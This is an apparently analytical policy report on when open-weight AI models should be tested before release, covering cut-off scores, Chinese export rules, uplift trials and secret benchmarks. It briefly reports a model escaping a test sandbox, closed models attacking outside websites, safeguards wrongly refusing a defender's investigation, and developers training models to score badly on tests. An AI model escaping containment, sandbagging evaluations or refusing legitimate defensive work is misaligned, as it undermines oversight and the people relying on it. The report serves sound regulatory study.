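If testing delayed every open-weight release by 30 days, the models available for download would always be 30 days older than they could have been. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is about 1.2 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 94 days behind the closed frontier at release instead of 64.

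Some of the people waiting for the weights would be defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attempted attack. A long delay could leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers have.

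The developer can make the delay less of a burden by offering the model through its own service while the tests continue, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Thinking Machines Lab suggests further stages, such as letting customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers or giving vetted defenders early access. The developer also learns from these stages how people use the model, but they don't help customers who need to keep their data on their own machines.

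A developer that finds a problem after publishing a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss, which by Casper and colleagues' count has more than three million downloads a month. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material.

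This asymmetry justifies delaying a model near the cut-off by a few weeks, but not indefinitely. A rule could set a deadline of 30 days and allow one extension if the model's score was still rising as the token budget increased and was within the margin of error of the cut-off. It would also have to specify what happens if the evaluators miss the deadline. If the developer could then publish automatically, a model could be released because there were too few testers to finish evaluating it.

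## Developers who are exempt or out of reach

A score above the threshold leads to a test only if the developer has to act on it. The US framework exempts open-weight models and makes testing voluntary for closed ones. Congress could change both by law, but a developer in Beijing could still release its weights without US approval.

The twelve open-weight releases used earlier to compare cut-offs give an idea of the size of this gap. Nine of them scored within eight points of the best model, so a rule with that cut-off would have had 75 percent coverage. But eleven of the twelve came from Chinese companies. If the rule had bound only American developers, OpenAI would have had to test gpt-oss-120b and nobody else would have had to test anything. Alibaba had published a higher-scoring model, Qwen3-235B Thinking, eleven days before gpt-oss came out. With a fixed cut-off of 150, the rule would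 have reached no American release at all. (The twelve releases end in July 2026, before Amazon published Ergo.)

### What China requires

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues found that they apply to both open and closed models but focus more on content control, intellectual property and user rights than on tests for unexpected abilities.

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed a rule that looks more like a capability threshold. It would require a licence to export the core technologies of large models, including their weights. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the requirement would apply to a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

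ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) identifies which models these numbers would catch. No released Chinese model had reached the compute figure by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could avoid that figure by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is harder to avoid but much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and a top-ten place for training efficiency or volume of use could count.

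It isn't clear whether Moonshot would need a licence to publish a successor to Kimi K3. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source release, which covers K3, but a new model's weights are private until the developer uploads them. The commerce ministry has also suggested automatic authorisation for open-source technology, which could make the licence a formality. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals on 3 December.

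Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. Registration lets the ministry see what is leaving the country, but it doesn't involve a safety test.

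Chinese developers have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen flagship. They link these decisions to the draft, which would also ban exports of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government systems. The draft can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai carried out its security review of GLM-5.3 two months before the ministries announced the draft. A foreign government can't rely on this caution, because each company decides for itself how much to hold back.

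### What the US and EU could do about foreign models

A government can make testing a condition of access to its market. The EU's AI Act comes close, because its testing duties apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Losing that market would matter to a developer with paying customers there, but much less to one that only posts files on Hugging Face.

If the developer refuses, the government can bar businesses from using the model. That would be very disruptive in the United States. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Once copies are in circulation, a ban would also mainly affect law-abiding companies and miss the people most likely to cause harm. Amodei wrote in his 27 July statement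 for Anthropic that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Duties on cloud providers could do more. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A host facing that liability might refuse to carry a model until it saw test results. It could also watch for misuse and close accounts, which would restore some of the control that is lost when a model's weights are published.

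This would work best for the largest models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more memory than a home computer has, so most of its users need someone else's servers. But an attacker with money could rent servers and load the model without telling the provider. Strict duties could also push honest users away from the most careful hosts. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes OpenAI strategist Dean Ball warning that scaring off the big cloud companies would "just drive startups to sketchier providers".

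Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers and extends its ban to models derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation or compression. These rules would protect government systems and probably influence contractors, but they would do nothing about criminals' copies of the models. They also depend on who made a model, so Moonshot would gain nothing under them by having its models tested. A purchasing rule that required a test report from every developer would give Moonshot a reason to have them tested.

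Chip controls apply before a model exists. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Amodei supports such controls partly because they make it harder to train models that American law doesn't cover. But the controls are hard to enforce. The Straits Times reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips. Efficient training also weakens the controls, and they have no effect on a model that is already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

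Of these options, only an agreement with China could reliably get a Chinese model tested before publication when its developer doesn't need Western customers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too. The October draft, which would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, provides some support for this view. China would be harder to persuade to restrict open models more generally. Fortune (2026) describes Xi Jinping as publicly occupying the same "pro-openness, anti-restriction" position as American defenders of open weights. An agreement would also apply only to future models.

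### Testing after release

Without such an agreement, governments can test a foreign model once they can download it. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, after DeepSeek published the weights on 24 April, and GLM-5.2 in July, a few weeks after its June release. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 after it launched on Moonshot's service but before the weights were published. They got an early result but had no power to delay the release.

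Testing an open model after its release can still reduce harm, even though the model can't be recalled. If testers find that it is good at turning security fixes into attacks, as GLM-5.3 was with Firefox, software makers have a reason to get their updates to users faster. Cloud providers could stop hosting the model or monitor it more closely. Testers can also use the result as a baseline to measure how much the next developer's model would add to what people can already download.

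Testing a model after release becomes less valuable with every week it takes, so a regulator should decide in advance which releases to test and reserve the staff and computing. It could still use a numeric cut-off to choose which downloaded models to test first, and it wouldn't need the developer's consent. This fallback is weakest in biology, because nobody can prepare a population for a new pathogen in the few days a software company can take to patch a flaw.

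### The case against restricting open models

The industry's main statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined soon afterwards. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

The signatories begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems. They argue that open weights let a university or a small company build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. A customer that holds the weights also keeps access if a supplier changes its terms. Competition between many developers and hosts keeps prices down and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

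On safety, they admit open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they think reliance on closed models is dangerous too. A closed model can be stolen, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few such models, each is a single point of failure. Open models let many independent teams find flaws and build safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools.

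The letter opposes bans and "premature restrictions". It doesn't reject testing, and it praises openness for allowing "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". A company could sign the letter and still accept a duty to test its most capable models, as long as the rule left the company a realistic chance of publishing them.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross makes a broader argument against formal regulation. He thinks it would strangle innovation and be out of date almost immediately, and he wants a flexible system that encourages companies and the government to share information. His argument has some merit, because a company that expects no penalty has less reason to hide a worrying result, and officials can change a voluntary test as soon as it stops working. But flexibility does little to get information from a company that doesn't take part, and the exemption for open models means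 their developers aren't even invited to.

### The case for one standard

Amodei's statement came three days after the letter, on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks (an alignment risk is that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). The requirement would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country, and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

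He mainly argues that tests should settle whether an open model is too dangerous to publish. Regulators then wouldn't have to assume that openness is safe or unsafe, and a developer that found a way to make open weights safer could show that it worked. He mentions modular training, which AE Studio and Anthropic have researched, as one possible way.

The same test can still affect open and closed models differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block a model after outside testers had assessed it, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. If a closed model proves good at designing pathogens, its developer can add filters, monitor users and try again. The developer of an open model doesn't have that option if users can remove the safeguards. Amodei's proposal could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of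 the most capable models, though it wouldn't ban open models as a category. The signatories have reason to worry about that effect even if they don't object to the tests.

### Who gains from testing rules

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives threaten that business. According to Axios, White House adviser David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its sales. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

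Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports burden the leading companies more than their challengers, because tests can be lighter for models behind the frontier and small companies can be exempt. He cited California's SB 53 as completely exempting companies below its revenue threshold, although some of them must still provide a basic transparency report. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, and that open weights only shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips. He thinks fair institutions could limit the leading companies' power, much as courts protect people who would do badly under mob justice.

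The reply works for a start-up well behind the frontier, but it is weaker for a small company that catches up, because that company would face the full tests with fewer staff and less money than Google or Anthropic. Judging models by capability has this drawback, which a regulator could reduce by paying for the tests. Exempting the company altogether would bring back the problem of revenue floors.

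The signatories have commercial interests. Zhou notes that Nvidia benefits when open models spread, because more companies need its chips. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an open-weight developer that also signed the letter.

Smaller companies' more immediate complaint is that they can't see the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Some feared that leaving open models out would hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that more than 25 organisations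 from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. A published numeric threshold would address much of this complaint, because any developer could check its own model against it.

### How much danger an open model adds

Supporters of open release often argue that a new model adds little to what people can already get, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did for Inkling. The argument is weakest for a model that is clearly ahead of every other open one, as Kimi K3 was in July.

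Comparing each release only with the last one can also allow a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with the best published model, and a rule allows any release that raises this figure by no more than 3 points. Five developers in a row could each add 3 points, bringing the success rate to 25 percent. If the rule compared every model with the original 10 percent, the second release would fail. Blocking it would achieve little, though, if a developer outside the rule had already published an equally capable model.

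Evidence of actual harm is growing but hard to interpret. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike was one of the letter's first signatories. We don't know how many of these attacks would have failed without an open model. Kimi K3, another open model, broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to breach other organisations. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and attacked outside websites, so this danger isn't specific to open weights.

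### Defenders and attackers

The signatories say defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. Hugging Face's experience supports this claim, because the company turned to open models when closed ones refused to help investigate a real attack. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are evidence against it, because defenders can't make every user install an update at once.

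Who gets access first may matter more than whether a model is open. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, which gave them some time to act. Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start by restricting Mythos Preview. A testing period before an open model is published could also give defenders a head start if vetted defenders could use the model during that period.

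The letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, while Amodei's strongest objection concerns biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a fear that needs testing. Public evidence on open models' biological abilities is limited, but this asymmetry between attack and defence is plausible. A regulator could reasonably set a stricter cut-off for biology than for hacking without settling the dispute over cybersecurity.

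### Lower risk or a shift to foreign models?

A rule that binds only American developers lowers risk if an American company would otherwise be the first to publish a dangerous capability. Eight of the twelve releases had the highest general score of any open model on the day they came out, and all eight were Chinese, so an American rule would not have delayed any of them. It might still have caught an American model with an unusual specialised skill, which general scores don't reveal.

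It is uncertain whether such a rule would push users towards Chinese models. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays a CNBC report that limits on American companies could have this effect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that exempting open models could also give Chinese companies a "boost". Chinese developers could gain either way, because their models are cheap and the US government cannot delay their release.

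The OpenRouter figure shows that many developers already use Chinese models without an American testing mandate to push them. It comes from one service and doesn't measure how much a mandate would add to that use. In June, an export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. That episode is a limited guide to a mandate's effect, because a sudden shutdown is much harsher than a 30-day test. A fair comparison would also need usage figures from before, during and after the shutdown.

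A move to foreign models would increase danger if those models had weaker safeguards, as GLM-5.2 did when CAISI asked it sensitive biological questions. But attackers can already use GLM-5.2 regardless of American law, so a domestic rule would mostly drive away businesses looking for a cheap model. Their switch would be more likely to lead to commercial dependence and security flaws than to a greater risk of pandemics. A light test that clears most American open models within days would give these businesses little reason to switch. It would also help the United States ask China for the same test, which is hard while the American framework exempts open models.

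## The evidence needed to set and check the number

A government that wants developers at home and abroad to accept its test must be able to defend the threshold it sets. Past releases can show whether a threshold catches the models the rule is meant for, but not whether models become dangerous at that level. A threshold could separate the strongest open-weight models from the rest even if all the models were harmless, or if much weaker ones were already dangerous. Establishing where danger begins requires evidence of harm, such as trials of what people can do with a model's help.

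### Testing a cut-off on past releases

A backtest applies a proposed rule to past releases to see what it would have done. It has five steps:

1. List every open-weight release over some period, including obscure ones.
2. Decide which of them were frontier releases, using a criterion that doesn't depend on the score under test.
3. Give each model the score that a regulator could have obtained before the developer published the weights.
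4. Work out the coverage and the false positives at each possible cut-off.
5. Repeat the count on later releases that played no part in choosing the cut-off.

The list matters because Epoch AI mostly scores models that might be near the frontier. A backtest limited to its index would leave out many weak models that no cut-off would flag, which would make the false positive rate look too high. It could also leave out a strong specialised model that nobody had benchmarked.

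Using only the scores available at the time keeps a backtest from overstating how well the rule would have worked. DeepSeek published V4 Pro in late April 2026, but Epoch's May edition had no score for it. Its score in the September edition was 149.2. A backtest using that score would include a decision that nobody could have made in April without running the benchmarks specially. The backtest should also apply the first screen to each model.

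The twelve releases used earlier to compare cut-offs show why the last step is necessary. All six released in 2025 were within 7 points of the best model. At the end of that year, a regulator who counted all six as frontier releases could have chosen a 7-point distance and reported 100 percent coverage. The same distance would have caught only two of the six released in 2026, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3.

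### Why the criterion has to be independent

Suppose a regulator defines a frontier open release as one within eight points of the best model on the ECI, and then checks how many of these releases an eight-point cut-off on the same index would catch. The result will be 100 percent whatever the models can do, because the definition and the cut-off are the same rule.

The problem is harder to spot when the two rules differ but use the same score. The earlier comparison counted the releases that had the highest ECI score of any open-weight model at the time. This can reveal some misses, but not those caused by errors in the index. If the ECI underrates a dangerous model, the model falls below the cut-off and is also missing from the list of releases that the cut-off should have caught.

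An independent criterion could be the judgement of experts who haven't seen the score, or the one-year definition from Brundage and colleagues if evaluators measure the year on benchmarks outside the index. It could also be a test for a specific danger, which is closest to the rule's purpose.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains data for such a check. The company ran its open-weight model, Beam, and twelve others on several biology tests. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Human experts scored 21.1 percent on the 107 questions Reflection used. The table compares five models' results with their ECI scores from September.

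| Model | ECI score | Virology test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 56.4% |
| Inkling (the larger version) | 148.7 | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 52.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 50.5% |

If a frontier release is defined as one that scores above 51 percent in virology, an ECI cut-off of 150 catches one of the three frontier releases and wrongly flags both Kimi models. Lowering the cut-off to 148 catches all three but still flags both Kimi models, and no cut-off on this general index separates the releases that meet the definition from those that don't.

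This example is too small to justify rejecting the index. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is about six questions. On another of Reflection's tests, which covers advanced biology more broadly, Kimi K3 came first with 47.9 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 38.2 percent. The line at 51 percent is also arbitrary, and easy to draw once the scores are known. A regulator should combine several tests and set the line before looking at the results.

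### What ten out of ten proves

Suppose a cut-off catches 10 of 10 past frontier releases. If its true coverage is c, and the releases are independent of one another, the chance of that perfect record is c^10. The lowest coverage that the record leaves plausible, at 95 percent one-sided confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

c = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

The result therefore supports only the claim that true coverage exceeds about 74 percent. A rule that misses one frontier release in four would still catch ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. To support a claim of at least 90 percent coverage, a cut-off would have to catch 29 out of 29 releases, and for 95 percent, 59 out of 59. Eight releases set a new high score for open-weight models in the 14 months to July 2026. At that rate, it would take more than four years to collect 29 releases, and the oldest would by then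 be a poor guide to new ones.

Even the 74 percent figure holds only if future releases resemble past ones. Moonshot published five of the twelve releases in the earlier comparison, and a regulator can learn less from successive versions of its Kimi model than from the same number of unrelated models. Developers also had no reason to avoid the cut-off before there was a rule. Once there is one, a developer can time a release around it or train a model to score badly.

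False positives are easier to estimate because harmless models are plentiful. If a cut-off flags none of 100 harmless models, its actual false positive rate is below 3 percent at the same confidence level.

### Novices in a laboratory

Evidence about the capability level at which models become dangerous is harder to collect. In early 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy listed as an open question how to set the minimum level of capability that would enable serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes one approach, the bottleneck assessment, in which evaluators test whether a model removes an obstacle that experts think stops most attackers, such as a lack of laboratory skill. The result is reliable only if the experts chose the right obstacle. A controlled trial doesn't depend on that choice, because it measures what people achieve with and without the model.

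Researchers often call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating every uplift study as a randomised trial, because only some assign people to groups at random. Without random assignment, a difference between the groups could come from the people instead of the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

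Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, against 6.6 percent of those without it. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. People with AI did tend to get further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

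The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Raising that chance to 80 percent would have taken roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

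The models' mistakes caused some of the failures. The original analysis of a DNA assembly task counted 56 participants with AI who had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right DNA fragments and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41 percent succeeded, about twice the rate in the original count. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

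### Biology on a computer and on paper

AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. But ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

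*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. A benchmark score therefore can't replace a test of laboratory ability. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was also one of the models that participants in the laboratory trial could use.

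The same gap appears in Reflection's work. All 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3 and 61 percent on a test about dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31 percent beats the median expert's. Reflection then gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, mainly because one person scored 56.

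Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial only weakly supports this, because it had no group working with the internet alone, and a trial with ten people per model could easily miss an ability that helps one novice in twenty. The one novice who is helped is the main concern when an attack could start a pandemic.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, comes closer to a threshold for harm. In the study, 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using a model that Amazon had not yet released and others using only the internet. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model.

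The researchers set the standard for material help beforehand. The model had to raise a score by at least 10 percent of the scale, and by more than chance would explain, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Depending on the type of weapon, experts judged that 19 to 69 percent of the AI-assisted plans contained expert-level instruction, so a rule triggered by expert-level answers would have flagged all four domains.

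Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model passed a second round of testing. These changes are a weaker remedy for an open-weight model.

None of these studies shows a capability level at which danger rises sharply. Each tested the models of one period, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. The laboratory trial covers models that score up to about 150 on the ECI, and Reflection's includes one at 157, but the tasks and participants were too different to put the results on the same curve. Finding a sharp rise would require running the same trial with models at several levels. Open-weight models suit this well because old versions stay available unchanged, so researchers could give Kimi K2, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 to three separate groups at the same time.

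### Attacks on realistic networks

Trials with people are possible in cybersecurity too. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Researchers gave 157 people challenges such as exploiting an operating system, half of them with AI tools and half without. They grouped participants by skill, which would help a regulator choose whom the cut-off should guard against, because a model that is no use to a beginner may still make a mediocre hacker much more effective.

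Other exercises test models working alone. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), agents attacked simulated company networks, moving from one machine to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called alias1 each succeeded at half of the challenges, and an earlier version of alias1 succeeded at 30 percent.

AISI's 32-step network attack can be used to compare models with different levels of general ability. Kimi K3, which scores about 5 points higher than GLM-5.2 on the ECI, got six steps further on average, and the best American models got more than eleven steps further than Kimi K3. The danger appears to rise steadily when measured in steps, but much more steeply when measured in completed attacks. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, and the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven.

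Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of getting through each step, and one failure ends the attack:

chance of completing the attack = p^32

If the model has a 90 percent chance of success at each step, it completes 3 percent of its attacks. This rises to 19 percent at 95 percent per step and 52 percent at 98 percent. In real attacks, steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but any task with many stages follows this pattern to some degree. In the laboratory trial, 68.8 percent of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, but only 5.2 percent finished all three core tasks.

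A regulator would do better to track how far models get through an attack than to wait for completed attacks, which would become common with little warning. The cut-off should be set where models pass most steps but still rarely finish.

### Records of real misuse

Actual attacks are more realistic than trials, but they are poor evidence for choosing a number. A report such as CrowdStrike's on DeepSeek doesn't show what would have happened without the model, or how many other attempts failed even with its help.

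A record of misuse would help set a cut-off only if it identified the model and version, any changes the attacker had made, what the attacker could already do, and whether the attack worked. The developer of a closed model can find much of this in its logs. But people who run open-weight models privately leave no such logs with the developer, so records will undercount misuse of the models the rule concerns. Records are better suited to showing that a cut-off was too high, which would be the case if someone used a model below it in a serious attack they couldn't otherwise have carried out.

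### What a classified benchmark does to checking

Keeping the NSA's cyber benchmark secret makes it harder to train models for the test. It also avoids exposing any unfixed flaws that the tasks may involve.

Outsiders can't backtest the threshold without both the models' scores and the cut-off, so they can't estimate how often the benchmark misses a dangerous model or flags a harmless one. If the NSA doesn't designate a model, the public can't tell whether it scored below the cut-off, whether anyone tested it, or whether the benchmark failed to measure the model's capabilities. Faulty benchmark questions are also likely to go unnoticed for longer when few people can read them.

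A columnist at Semafor pointed out in August 2026 that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. The columnist also partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the science is too young for any test to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework's real use is to give the government an early look at new abilities, some of which it may want to keep to itself. That justifies secrecy for intelligence gathering, but it is a weaker reason to hide a cut-off that decides which companies must delay a release.

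The NSA could disclose a good deal about the test without revealing the questions. Error rates would be the easiest to publish. The agency could release the number of tasks, how much scores vary when it repeats the test, and how many flagged models turned out to be harmless. But a claim such as "the benchmark caught nine of ten dangerous models" would mean little unless the agency also explained how it decided which ten were dangerous. Nobody outside the agency could verify the figures.

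Reviewers with security clearance could read the benchmark questions, check the answers and rerun the backtest. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, found no apparent role for independent evaluators in the order's benchmarking process. They also proposed a reserve of experts who already have clearance, whom the government could call on in an emergency. These experts could review the benchmark at other times. They could report their work in the way Brundage and colleagues suggest for company audits, with a full version for regulators and a redacted one for the public. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, so it would matter who chose and paid them.

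A public companion test would let anyone take part. The NSA would publish a set of similar but less sensitive tasks, which developers could use to estimate whether their models were likely to reach the secret cut-off. The NSA would need to report how well the two tests agree, and a single agreement rate could mislead. Suppose 50 models take both tests and 5 reach the secret cut-off. If the companion test flags 4 of those 5 and 4 others, the tests agree on 45 of the 50 models, or 90 percent. But half of its 8 flags are false alarms, and it misses one of the 5 models that reach the cut-off.

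Developers would also start training on the public questions. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping a representative set of questions private and measuring the difference between public and private scores. A model that does much better on the public set was probably trained on those questions. The NSA could report that difference for each model without revealing any of the private questions.

Giving outside reviewers clearance would help most in checking whether the threshold is right, while a companion test would be most useful to a small developer that wants to know where its model falls relative to the threshold. Published error rates would be useful in either case, but if they were the only evidence, the public would have to trust the agency's account of its own mistakes.

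### When to change the number

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The same practice would suit a capability threshold. A regulator could publish the events that will trigger a review when it first sets the number, which would make it harder for companies or officials to argue for a change only when it suited them.

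A missed release should be one such event, because there are so few frontier releases that a single miss can change the coverage estimate substantially. If a cut-off has caught 10 of 10 releases and then misses the eleventh, the minimum coverage that the record supports falls from 74 to 64 percent. If full testing clears a long run of flagged models, that would be a reason to raise the number or improve the light test.

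New ways of using old models should also prompt a review. Every six months, a regulator could retest a few published open-weight models with the latest tools and fine-tuning methods. If their scores rose by more than the margin that the cut-off allows for later improvement, the cut-off would be too high.

The way capability is measured can also change. Any cut-off based on the ECI would have needed review when Epoch switched to a different statistical model in November 2026. It would also need review if most leading models scored near 100 percent on a benchmark, or if the difference between public and private results grew.

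The regulator should also reconsider the number when evidence about harm changes. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the 2025 laboratory trial as a snapshot to compare with later results. If a repeat with current models found that many more novices finished the core tasks, the regulator would have a reason to lower the biology cut-off. Faster delivery of security fixes might justify raising the hacking cut-off. Gupta and colleagues expect their thresholds will need recalibrating as models improve.

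An expiry date would cover changes that nobody had listed. Results also arrive slowly. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. If the number lapsed after a year unless the regulator renewed it, someone would at least have to look at the new evidence. Each revision leaves less evidence for checking the number, because releases used to choose the new cut-off cannot also test it.
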